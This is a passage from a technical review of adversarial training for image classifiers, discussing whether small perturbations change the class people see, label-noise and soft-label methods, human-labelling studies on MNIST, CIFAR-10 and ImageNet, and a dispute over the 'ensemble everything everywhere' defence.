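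Their test of LPIPS is circular. They counted attacks on an adversarially trained network as oracle-sensitive and attacks on an ordinary network as oracle-invariant. LPIPS distances from an adversarially trained network separated the two groups, and distances from AlexNet did not. But the AlexNet version best matched people's answers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. A noticeable change and a change of class may be different things, or the type of attack may be a poor guide to either, and only human labels could settle the question.

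Addepalli and colleagues also tried replacing LPIPS with a second network. They trained it to tell whether a perturbation was made for the picture it was paired with or for another picture in the batch, reasoning that a class-changing perturbation follows the shapes in its own picture. The results were almost as good as with LPIPS, but this network was not trained on human answers either.

There is direct evidence that networks unreliably label images made to attack them. Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers on images that targeted them, and the classifiers matched people's answers no more often than chance. The images do not always look natural, but people classified them consistently, so a lack of recognisable content does not explain the result. OA-AT's estimates are probably better than chance, because Reznik and colleagues selected images on which classifiers strongly disagreed.

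A direct check, with ten judgements on each of 1,000 pictures from both types of attack, would cost only about $480 at the wages Reznik and colleagues paid.

### Training on people's answers

Rauter and colleagues did train on human labels, and their best compromise was to mix the 500 labelled digits with ordinary PGD examples. Whether this is the best choice depends on what attackers do. Let ψ be the share of attacks that are invariance-based. Rauter and colleagues combine a network's two robustness scores as

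ψ × (agreement with people) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy under PGD).

If the two kinds of attack are equally common, the jointly trained network scores 75.0%, the purely adversarially trained one 73.4% and the ordinary one 40.0%. The jointly trained network is the best of the three when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. The purely adversarially trained network is best if invariance-based attacks are rarer than that, and the ordinary one is best if they are more common.

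The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 steps, the joint network had reached 87% under PGD and 76% agreement with people, better than its final 79% and 71%. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping training early, but they used the test results to find the peak, so a fresh test would probably give lower figures.

Correct labels alone were not enough. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on only the 500 human-labelled digits, its agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 77.9%, and it still had no defence against PGD. Five hundred pictures from one algorithm may be too few for a network to learn which changes matter to people.

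Rauter and colleagues describe the automatic label as that of the "starting input". If they mean the digit before its alteration, the automatic label is the original label, and their comparison shows that an ordinary network's accuracy can collapse when training keeps original labels on pictures designed to change class. Such pictures are far less common among ordinary attacks at 8/255.

OA-AT can estimate a label for any picture the attack produces, but nobody has checked the estimates. Rauter and colleagues' experiment used real answers, but only for a fixed set of pictures that did not change with the network. Addepalli and colleagues could have tested their finished network on pictures that people had relabelled, such as the digits Tramèr and colleagues published, but they reported no such test. So it is unknown whether OA-AT reduces invariance-based errors at all. In 2026, *A New Kind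 of Adversarial Example* noted a related gap, which is that nobody knows whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the model's answer unchanged.

### Protecting the part that shows the class

A later approach estimates where the class is visible and keeps the attack away from it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give each training picture a salience map M, which is 1 where a pixel matters for recognising the object and 0 elsewhere. Training computes the usual perturbation δ and then replaces it with

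δ′ = δ × (1 − M),

which leaves the important pixels untouched. The picture then keeps its original label.

People can make the map by marking the regions they relied on. For a dataset of 200 bird species, Redgrave and Czajka used outlines that people had already drawn. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they made the maps with an adversarially trained network. They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the network's output and marked the smallest set of pixels that accounted for at least half the total effect.

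This solves the timing problem because a map of the original picture can be used throughout training. Redgrave and Czajka report higher accuracy on unperturbed pictures and robustness at least as good as before, with the largest gains against small perturbations. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, which can alter any pixel.

However, the map does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Adding strokes to the empty background can turn a 3 into an 8 without changing any pixel of the original digit. The approach is better suited to photographs, where the background usually has little to do with the class. Researchers also disagree about which pixels to protect. PART, an earlier method that Redgrave and Czajka compare with theirs, instead reduces the perturbation outside the regions important to the network's prediction.

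Redgrave and Czajka also ran a study with people but, like Laidlaw and colleagues, they asked whether a change was noticeable, not which class the picture showed.

A simpler method adjusts the label by the size of the perturbation alone. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes CAT, which sets a separate radius for each picture and uses it to decide how much of the label's probability to move to other classes. This needs neither people nor a model's guess about the altered picture. But two pictures with the same radius get equally soft labels, even if one still clearly shows a frog and the other could be a deer.

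## The case for treating the label as a distribution

An oracle label is a single class, so it can't show a gradual shift in people's answers. Suppose 90 of 100 judges call a picture a frog and 10 call it a deer, and after an attack the split is 60 to 40. "Frog" is still the most common answer, so under a majority rule the attack has preserved the label, even though the share of judges who say "deer" has quadrupled. Researchers who treat the label as a distribution take these proportions as the correct answer. By that standard, a training target that gives "frog" a probability of 1 is slightly wrong for the original picture and badly wrong for the perturbed one.

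Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to training data. They give each picture x a true label distribution P(Y | x), which for photographs can be read as the split among a large panel of judges. An attack changes this distribution, but adversarial training still gives the attacked picture the original's label. The mismatch is a form of label noise, which they define as the share of training pictures whose assigned label differs from the true one.

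### How a shift in opinion becomes label noise

Dong and colleagues measure the mismatch by the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q,

½ × sum over classes j of |P(j) − Q(j)|.

For the frog, this is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3. They prove that label noise is at least the average distance between the assigned and true distributions, minus a small allowance for sampling error.

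In a large set of pictures like this one, each would have an assigned label drawn from the old 90/10 split and a true label drawn from the new 60/40 split. The assigned label would be "frog" for 90% of the pictures and the true label for 60%. Pictures where both labels are "frog" count equally towards the two figures, so the 30-point difference must come from pictures where the labels disagree. At least 30% of the assigned labels are therefore wrong. If the two labels are drawn independently, 42% are wrong. The general proof makes the same subtraction for every class. With 50,000 training pictures and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points.

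Datasets usually give each picture one fixed label. If all these pictures are labeled "frog", the distance is 0.4 and 40% of the labels are wrong. Ten of those 40 percentage points existed before the attack, because 10% of judges already said "deer". Dong and colleagues exclude such errors by assuming the original dataset has none.

The noise can be large because an attack perturbs every training picture. If each perturbation moves 10% of the probability away from the original class, the effect is like mislabelling a tenth of the dataset.

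To estimate how far an attack moves the distribution, Dong and colleagues derive a second bound. Leaving out the sampling allowance, it is

label noise ≥ (ε/2) × (1 − q) × (σ_m/L) − (ε²/4) × σ_M.

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label, L limits how steeply that probability can change, and σ_m and σ_M limit its curvature. For small ε, the guaranteed noise grows with the size of the perturbation and the ambiguity of the pictures. If everyone agrees on the label of every original picture, q is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any noise.

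This version assumes that the attacker works directly against the true distribution and so knows which changes would sway people. A real attacker has only a network. To cover this case, Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network's probabilities approximate the true ones, and they subtract an allowance for the approximation error from the bound. That allowance also grows in proportion to ε, so the bound can drop below zero. The theory therefore explains how perturbations could create label noise, but not how much they create at 8/255.

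### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training pictures keeps rising. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%.

They attribute the fall to label noise. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise wrong labels, which makes it less reliable on new pictures. To test this, they perturbed 5,000 training pictures once, froze the results and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255 but not with unperturbed pictures. Random noise with a radius of 80/255, strong enough to bring the test error to a similar level, caused no overfitting either.

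Random noise is unlikely to make a frog look like a deer, so the contrast fits the proposed explanation. But adversarial perturbations also contain patterns that networks respond to and people ignore, so the experiment cannot show that people would have answered differently.

Other observations support the same conclusion. Overfitting weakened at smaller radii and when the training set contained only pictures that an ensemble of networks labelled confidently. With a large network and a fixed learning rate, the robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had previously seen this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, in ordinary training, where it often requires a lot of label noise.

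### Correcting the labels

Dong and colleagues propose replacing the copied label with an estimate of the new distribution. They first train one network adversarially in the usual way. They then train another, using the finished network's class probabilities for each perturbed picture as part of its target:

target = λ × f(x*; T) + (1 − λ) × (original label).

The temperature T divides the finished network's scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes its predictions less confident. The weight λ controls how much of the original label remains. If the finished network gives the perturbed frog a 50% chance of being a frog, then λ = 0.8 produces a target of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the judges. The mixed target in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training has a similar form but uses the predictions of the network still in training.

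Knowledge distillation trains one network on another's probabilities. Earlier work had already combined it with adversarial training, using T = 2 and λ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues instead choose the values of T and λ that give the best predictions on a held-out set of perturbed pictures. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

| Dataset | Original labels | Distillation, preset values | Distillation, tuned values |
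|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35%, then 41.42% | 48.76%, then 46.33% | 49.05%, then 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, then 19.75% | 25.77%, then 23.58% | 26.36%, then 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20%, then 15.40% | 17.86%, then 17.18% | 18.29%, then 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the late fall shrinks from 5.93 points to 0.25. Stopping training at the peak could avoid much of that fall, so the fairer comparison is with the ordinary network at its best. The corrected network ends 1.45 points above that under attack and 1.80 points above it on unperturbed pictures, but it requires training a second network. These scores use the original labels, so they do not show whether the network's probabilities moved closer to people's.

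### CIFAR-10H and training on human disagreement

Researchers have measured human label distributions for unperturbed pictures. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each, and published them as CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person sorted 200 pictures into the ten classes, without a time limit or an option to decline. The researchers excluded 14 participants for failing checks with obvious pictures. At $1.50 a session, wages came to about $3,900, or 0.75 cents per judgement, less than a third of what Reznik and colleagues paid. About 30% of the pictures account for most of the disagreement.

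Peterson and colleagues then tested whether learning these proportions makes a network harder to fool. They further trained eight networks, already trained on CIFAR-10, on the newly judged pictures, once with the original labels and once with the human distributions. Neither version used adversarial training. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step, average accuracy at 4/255 was 20.8% with the original labels and 24.5% with the human ones. Five networks improved, including a Wide ResNet that went from 24% to 35%. One stayed the same and two got slightly worse. Training on the human distributions also reduced the loss under attack by roughly half on average.

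PGD erased nearly all of this advantage, cutting accuracy to 0% with the original labels and 1% with the human ones. The lower loss is also weak evidence of robustness, because a less certain network incurs a smaller loss on each mistake, even if it makes just as many. Human distributions for clean pictures are therefore no substitute for adversarial training. Peterson and colleagues did not combine the two.

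### An estimated limit on robustness

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses CIFAR-10H to estimate intrinsic robustness, the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach. Every imperfect classifier has an error region, the set of pictures it gets wrong. An attacker can succeed on any picture within ε of that region. For a given error rate, the most robust classifier is therefore the one whose error region has the fewest other pictures within ε of it.

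Earlier estimates looked for such a region without considering labels. They could place it deep inside a class, among pictures that any sensible classifier would get right. Zhang and Evans instead require the errors to fall on pictures that people find ambiguous. They score the label uncertainty of each picture as

1 − (share of judges who chose the dataset's label) + (largest share for any other class).

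The 90/10 frog scores 0.2, and a 60/40 picture scores 0.8. The maximum score, 2, means that every judge chose the same class and it differed from the assigned label. The leading robust models of the time misclassified pictures with an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans therefore required an average score of at least 0.17 in the error region.

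For classifiers that get at least 8% of unperturbed pictures wrong, they estimate a maximum robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255. Ignoring the labels gives an estimate of 90%. The best model at the time reached 66%, and the leader in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.28%. The newer model gets only 6.4% of unperturbed pictures wrong, so the 82% limit does not strictly apply to it.

The estimated limit could also change. The threshold of 0.17 reflects the mistakes of models from 2021, and a future classifier might make different ones. The program also searches for the error region step by step and may miss a region with fewer pictures nearby. Finding such a region would raise the estimated limit.

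Zhang and Evans also let a robust model abstain on the 2% of test pictures with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all the excluded pictures. Ambiguous pictures are thus a source of failures, but excluding the most uncertain 2% recovers less than one point. A deployed system would also need a way to recognise such pictures without a panel of judges.

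### The missing distribution after an attack

CIFAR-10H contains no judgements of perturbed pictures. This matters less to Zhang and Evans, who use the human answers only to decide where errors are likely. The correction by Dong and colleagues needs the distribution after the attack, which they estimate with a network. They acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate if the network is not carefully regularised during training. They also say that adjusting T and λ improves the estimate for the training set as a whole but not for each picture.

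Networks estimate human disagreement poorly even without an attack. Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure the mismatch between networks' predictions and the human distributions. The averaged predictions of their eight conventionally trained networks scored 0.41, while a single Wide ResNet trained further on human answers scored 0.27 on pictures it had not seen. When Zhang and Evans used a model's probabilities to look for mislabelled pictures, the results did not match the errors that people recognised.

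Another difficulty is that Dong and colleagues choose T and λ using a clean validation set that they perturb but do not relabel. The procedure therefore favours probabilities that predict the original label. Even if an attack made every frog look convincingly like a deer, a target of "frog" would still score best.

Their best reply is an experiment in which they set the true distribution themselves. They blended each CIFAR-10 picture with one from another class, kept the first picture's label and treated the blending proportions as the true distribution, so a blend of 70% frog and 30% lorry would have a distribution of 70/30. They then calculated the best temperature and λ for each picture. The best temperature was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 for correctly classified pictures, and the best λ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 for misclassified ones. This supports using one pair of settings for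 all pictures. It does not validate the estimates against people, because the experiment did not test whether 30% of viewers would call that blend a lorry.

### Soft labels and hard pictures in recent work

Better scores do not show that the estimated labels are right, because soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, can improve scores for other reasons. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that there is still no unified explanation of why soft labels raise peak accuracy and reduce robust overfitting. Some methods use soft labels for a different purpose. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) varies their softness by class to make robustness more even across classes.

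Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, soften labels according to how hard each picture is to learn. They count how often the network misclassifies the unperturbed picture during the first 90 epochs and rescale the result to a difficulty score s between 0 and 1. The original class then receives a probability of

1 − (1 − λ) × s,

and the other classes share the rest equally. The easiest picture keeps its full label, and the hardest gives its class only λ.

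On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method raised accuracy under a strong adaptive attack from 51.80% to 54.03%. Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, gave only 51.99%, so it matters which pictures get soft labels. Knowing which other class a picture resembles may matter much less, because the method doesn't use that information or the perturbed picture. In a longer comparison it scored 53.98%, slightly above the 53.49% of a method that combines distillation with weight averaging.

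Lee and colleagues also found that a network trained adversarially on the whole dataset could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training pictures, but a network trained without those pictures scored 0% on them. They conclude that networks only memorise these pictures. Giving the hardest pictures random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, while giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest lowered it.

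The original labels of the hard pictures are not simply wrong, since ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest gave 77.60% accuracy on unperturbed test pictures, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard pictures gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below chance. Dong and colleagues' account could explain this if the labels were right for the original pictures but wrong for the perturbed ones. But the same result would follow if people could still recognise the perturbed pictures and the network could not.

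Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, favour an explanation based on the limits of the network. They trained 60 models of each network design, using six methods and ten random starts, and looked for training pictures that all 60 models misclassified under attack, even at each model's peak. Of the 50,000 training pictures, all 60 models misclassified 5,217 for ResNet-18, 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. If wrong labels were the cause, the count should not have fallen so much with a larger network. The 1,559 pictures that remain may include some that are truly ambiguous.

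In their theory, a network that cannot detect the features identifying a picture memorises irrelevant details to reproduce its label. A soft label prevents this only if the network supplying it (the teacher) is uncertain about that picture. Lee and Chung tested this with five distillation methods. After its peak, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points with a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable pictures and 0.53 points with an uncertain one. Final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one.

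Across a wider set of teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students. This counts against the label-noise account if greater robustness means a better estimate of human opinion. But a robust teacher can be overconfident, so the result does not rule that account out. On the unlearnable pictures, the helpful teacher's uncertainty, measured by entropy, averaged 1.88, close to the 2.30 of an even spread over ten classes.

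If Dong and colleagues are right, people should disagree about the perturbed versions of the pictures that cause overfitting, whereas if Lee and Chung are right, people should still recognise most of them. Neither group collected human labels for the perturbed pictures.

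## Do attacks within the usual bounds change what people see?

Few studies have asked people to name the class of an attacked picture. On handwritten digits, attacks within the standard bound change some of the labels people give. On CIFAR-10, a study with three human raters suggests that about 7% of the test pictures no longer show their original class after an attack. On ImageNet, people change their answers under perturbations about five times larger than the benchmark allows, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do so within that limit.

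### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits with a program that could take a training digit from another class, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels in the 28-by-28-pixel picture, and slant or resize it. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the program picked the altered 3 closest to the 8 and marked the pixels where the two differed by more than half the brightness range.

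Only some of those pixels need to change to turn one digit into another. For example, removing the left side of an 8's loops makes it a 3, regardless of changes at the ends of the strokes. The program therefore grouped the marked pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used an image generator to estimate which result looked most like a real digit. This halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful digits differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

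For the ℓ∞ bound, the program chose a target class that tends to work, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original was a 1, and blended the two digits as far as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

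| Allowed change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A small number of pixels (ℓ0) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞) | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel (ℓ∞) | Hand | 88% |

All raters gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% did on the other two, so carelessness cannot explain these figures. The 55% may be a few points too high, given the inconsistent counts in the two papers.

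At the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, even a person editing images by hand changed only about a quarter of the labels. At 0.4, which can leave only half as much contrast between stroke and background as 0.3, the same person changed 88%. That is more than twice the program's rate, so the automated rates are lower limits on what a skilled attacker could do.

### Robust models and the relabelled digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the digits that people had relabelled. The table shows four of the models, and its last two columns give their agreement with the new human labels.

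| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 1% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white. It and the ℓ∞-trained model are by far the most robust at the 0.3 bound, but neither detected a single change of digit there. All six models were poor at detecting these changes, though the undefended network did best in every comparison. Robustness does not fully explain the ranking, since the ℓ2-trained model has almost no ℓ∞ robustness and still did much worse than the undefended one.

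The samples are small. The percentages at 0.3 are consistent with a sample of 21 digits, so one digit would move a score by almost five points. The models did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4, which may seem odd. Tramèr and colleagues explain that when a smaller change is enough to alter the human label, a model is less likely to react to it.

The certified classifier is still the starkest case. Its guaranteed accuracy was 87%, but it agreed with people on 63% of the automated digits at 0.4 and 12% of the handmade ones. A program that always repeated the original label would have scored about the same, because people gave a different label to 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

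### Why the ordinary test set hid the problem

None of this lowers a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, because that set contains no digits altered in this way. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of equally tidy digits might not include them. A model can therefore rely on what they call overly robust features, such as the number of bright pixels.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Ordinary MNIST digits lose almost nothing in this step because they are already almost purely black and white. Now suppose an attacker takes a 1 and adds the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.4. The threshold turns the added strokes black again, so the network receives exactly the same picture as before. No change smaller than 0.5 to a purely black and white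 digit can affect this classifier, which makes it perfectly robust by the usual measure but also guarantees that it misses the 4.

They also built an artificial task in which a standard robustness test finds only half of a model's weaknesses. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, with one class at distance 1 from the centre and the other at distance 1.3. The classifier calculates the distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. For a random point, the ten missing coordinates account for about 2% of the squared distance, so the classifier is almost always right.

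An attacker can move a point on the inner sphere outward along the ten coordinates the classifier ignores until it reaches the outer sphere. The point's true class changes, but the classifier still gives the same answer. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance from the center lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then underestimates that distance and wrongly changes its answer. An attack that only looks for changed answers succeeds on the outer sphere but never on the inner one, so anyone who ran only that test would conclude that the inner class was safe.

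### From digits to photographs

These results come from MNIST, where the usual bounds are unusually large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as robustness improved.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already found that two photographs can differ by less than the thresholds then in use and still look like different things to people. Tramèr and colleagues cite this work as showing that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an ImageNet cat that looks like a shower curtain print after a change of 16/255. Both changes are well above today's leaderboard bounds, although some CIFAR-10 defences of the time were meant to withstand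 changes of 32/255.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues, tests the bound the leaderboard uses. Their best model correctly classified 93.68% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test pictures, and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures the model got wrong.

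GPT-4 gave the original class for 44.12% of the perturbed pictures. The three people averaged about 64%, judging from the overall estimate that Bartoldson and colleagues report. On the same pictures without the perturbation, the people scored about 25 points higher on average, and each scored at least 21 points higher. Since the raters, the classes and the photographs were the same, the perturbation must account for most of the difference.

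The comparison also means that people misread about one in nine of these pictures before any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the ones a strong model fails on are probably harder than average. The average person misread 36% of the pictures under attack, but perhaps 11 percentage points of that would have been errors without the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 pictures invalid. About 280 of these (39%) are deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people picked the same wrong class. Many of the deceptive pictures seem to have gained features of birds, deer or dogs that the original photographs lack. The other invalid pictures show no clear object. One rater said that the attack sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

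Training pictures may have the same problem. In one example, ten steps of PGD, the weaker attack used during training, changed a picture of a horse so that it could show either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still use the label "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation and did not count how often it happens.

### Rescoring the benchmark

Removing the invalid pictures leaves 9,273. The model classified 7,371 of these correctly, which raises its score to 79.49%. The estimate for people counts the same 7,371 as correct and adds the number that the average person got right among the pictures the model got wrong.

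| Pictures scored | Best model | Estimated upper limit for people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.75 points |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 16.97 points |

Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap between them hardly changes. Invalid pictures make 100% an unrealistic target on this benchmark, but they don't explain why the model is so far behind people. Nearly three quarters of the model's errors were on pictures that passed the validity test, and the average person got about 83% of those pictures right.

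Another option is to give the deceptive pictures their new human label. When the model and most people agree that an attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog, "dog" is the oracle label and the model's answer is correct. Counting those 280 or so pictures as correct, and leaving out only the ambiguous ones, gives a score of about 80.1%. This is close to the score from removing the deceptive pictures too, which suggests that finding them matters more than whether they are then removed or relabelled.

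The rescoring is biased in the model's favor, however. People looked only at the model's failures, so the procedure could remove only pictures that had counted against the model. Removing invalid pictures from the 7,371 successes as well would lower the score a little. If there were 500 of them, it would fall from 79.49% to 78.3%.

The limit for people would also drop by about 0.7 points for every 1% of the 7,371 pictures that they would misread. The limit is based on people's accuracy on pictures designed to fool a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that an attack aimed at people could lower that accuracy further.

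Deleting the same 727 photographs would not correct the rest of the leaderboard, because AutoAttack makes new perturbations for each model. The attack on one model may spoil a photograph that the attack on another does not. Each model would therefore need its own round of human labelling.

The study also had only three raters, who worked at home or in the office over several days, on a web page that showed them their score after each batch. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and published some of the pictures as an online quiz so that others could add answers. The 25-point drop is large enough that a good deal of error would not erase it. The figure of 727 depends much more on how these three people used the words "high confidence".

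### The limit predicted by the scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit by a different route. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, and fitted a formula that predicts a network's test loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Most of the training pictures came from image generators, so the team also estimated what would happen if generated pictures had the same statistics as real ones. In that case E is 0.48. To turn loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the results of their networks:

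accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the 90.46% estimated for people. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid pictures cause both limits.

The match could be partly luck. Their other formula for the effect of data quality gives E = 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. With one of the best image generators they actually had, the first formula gives E = 0.56, or 83.8%. All these figures are also very large extrapolations. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations by their estimate, hundreds of millions of times more than they used for their best model.

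The two limits also need not coincide, because a CIFAR-10 network could pass 90% by ignoring changes that people notice, as the certified MNIST classifier does. So 90% is a limit for a model that responds to changes as people do, and a higher score would be a reason to check for invariance-based errors. The record in 2026, 75.28%, is still far below 90%.

### The dispute over a defence that seemed to fail like a person

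A disagreement in 2024 and 2025 raised the same issue about a single defence. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed "ensemble everything everywhere", a classifier that makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and combines the predictions of classifiers attached to many layers of one network. They reported high robust accuracy without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced recognisable shapes. For example, an attack that started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features.

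Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, concluded that the defense's robustness was mostly illusory. In the first version of the report, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, they reported robust accuracy close to zero, but that version contained a mistake, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

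The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within the bound of 8/255, but the attack measured the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture, so the perturbation kept growing. When Fort reran the code, the perturbation was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. One published example had a perturbation of 83/255, which anyone can see. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior member of the team, both acknowledged the error in December 2024.

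Fort then attacked a stronger version of the defence within the correct bound and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Some of the successful attacks seemed to change what the pictures showed. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two of these attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes. The attacks had changed the model's label from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other, and most of the audience chose the new labels too. Fort argues that benchmarks should not automatically count such cases as failures.

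Two pictures chosen by the speaker can illustrate the effect but can't show how often it happens. The short list of answers may also have helped, since Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depends heavily on which answers people can choose from.

The corrected report by Zhang and colleagues includes a second team's independent attack and still finds that the defence is weak. The table shows the defence's robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test pictures from each dataset.

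| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on images made against a simplified copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best result for each picture from both teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack did badly because the defence masks its gradients, so the gradient at a picture doesn't point towards nearby adversarial examples. Much of the masking came from the rule that combines the predictions. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, attacked the simplified copy, and used the resulting images against the real defence. Their CIFAR-100 result is compatible with Fort's 20%, because Fort used a larger model that was not publicly available.

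Invalid pictures cannot explain the defence's whole drop in accuracy from 62%. It got about 11 of the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures right, so about 82 of its 89 failures would have to be invalid for their removal to bring accuracy back to 62%. If the share of failures that were invalid were the same as Bartoldson and colleagues found for their model, removing them would raise the score only to about 15%.

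Fort's broader point still holds, though. Zhang and colleagues say that some of their own perturbations are clearly interpretable, including one that turns a cat into a dog, while others are not. They warn that recognisable perturbations do not prove robustness, and mention an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but gave weak protection. Neither side collected human labels for the attacked pictures beyond the show of opinion in the lecture hall, so the share that changed class is unknown.

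### ImageNet and perturbations made with robust models

On larger photographs, what people see depends strongly on which network the attacker uses. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed ImageNet pictures from nine animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab. They made the perturbations with one ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes.

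When perturbations of ℓ2 size 30 were made with the network trained at a bound of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph from the target class, which had worked on digits, had no effect within this size limit.

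The short viewing time does not seem to explain the result, since Gaziv and colleagues found little difference between results at 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. They also corrected for careless answers, using trials with a plain blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person clicked at random. The evidence about individual pictures is weak, because some had answers from only two people.

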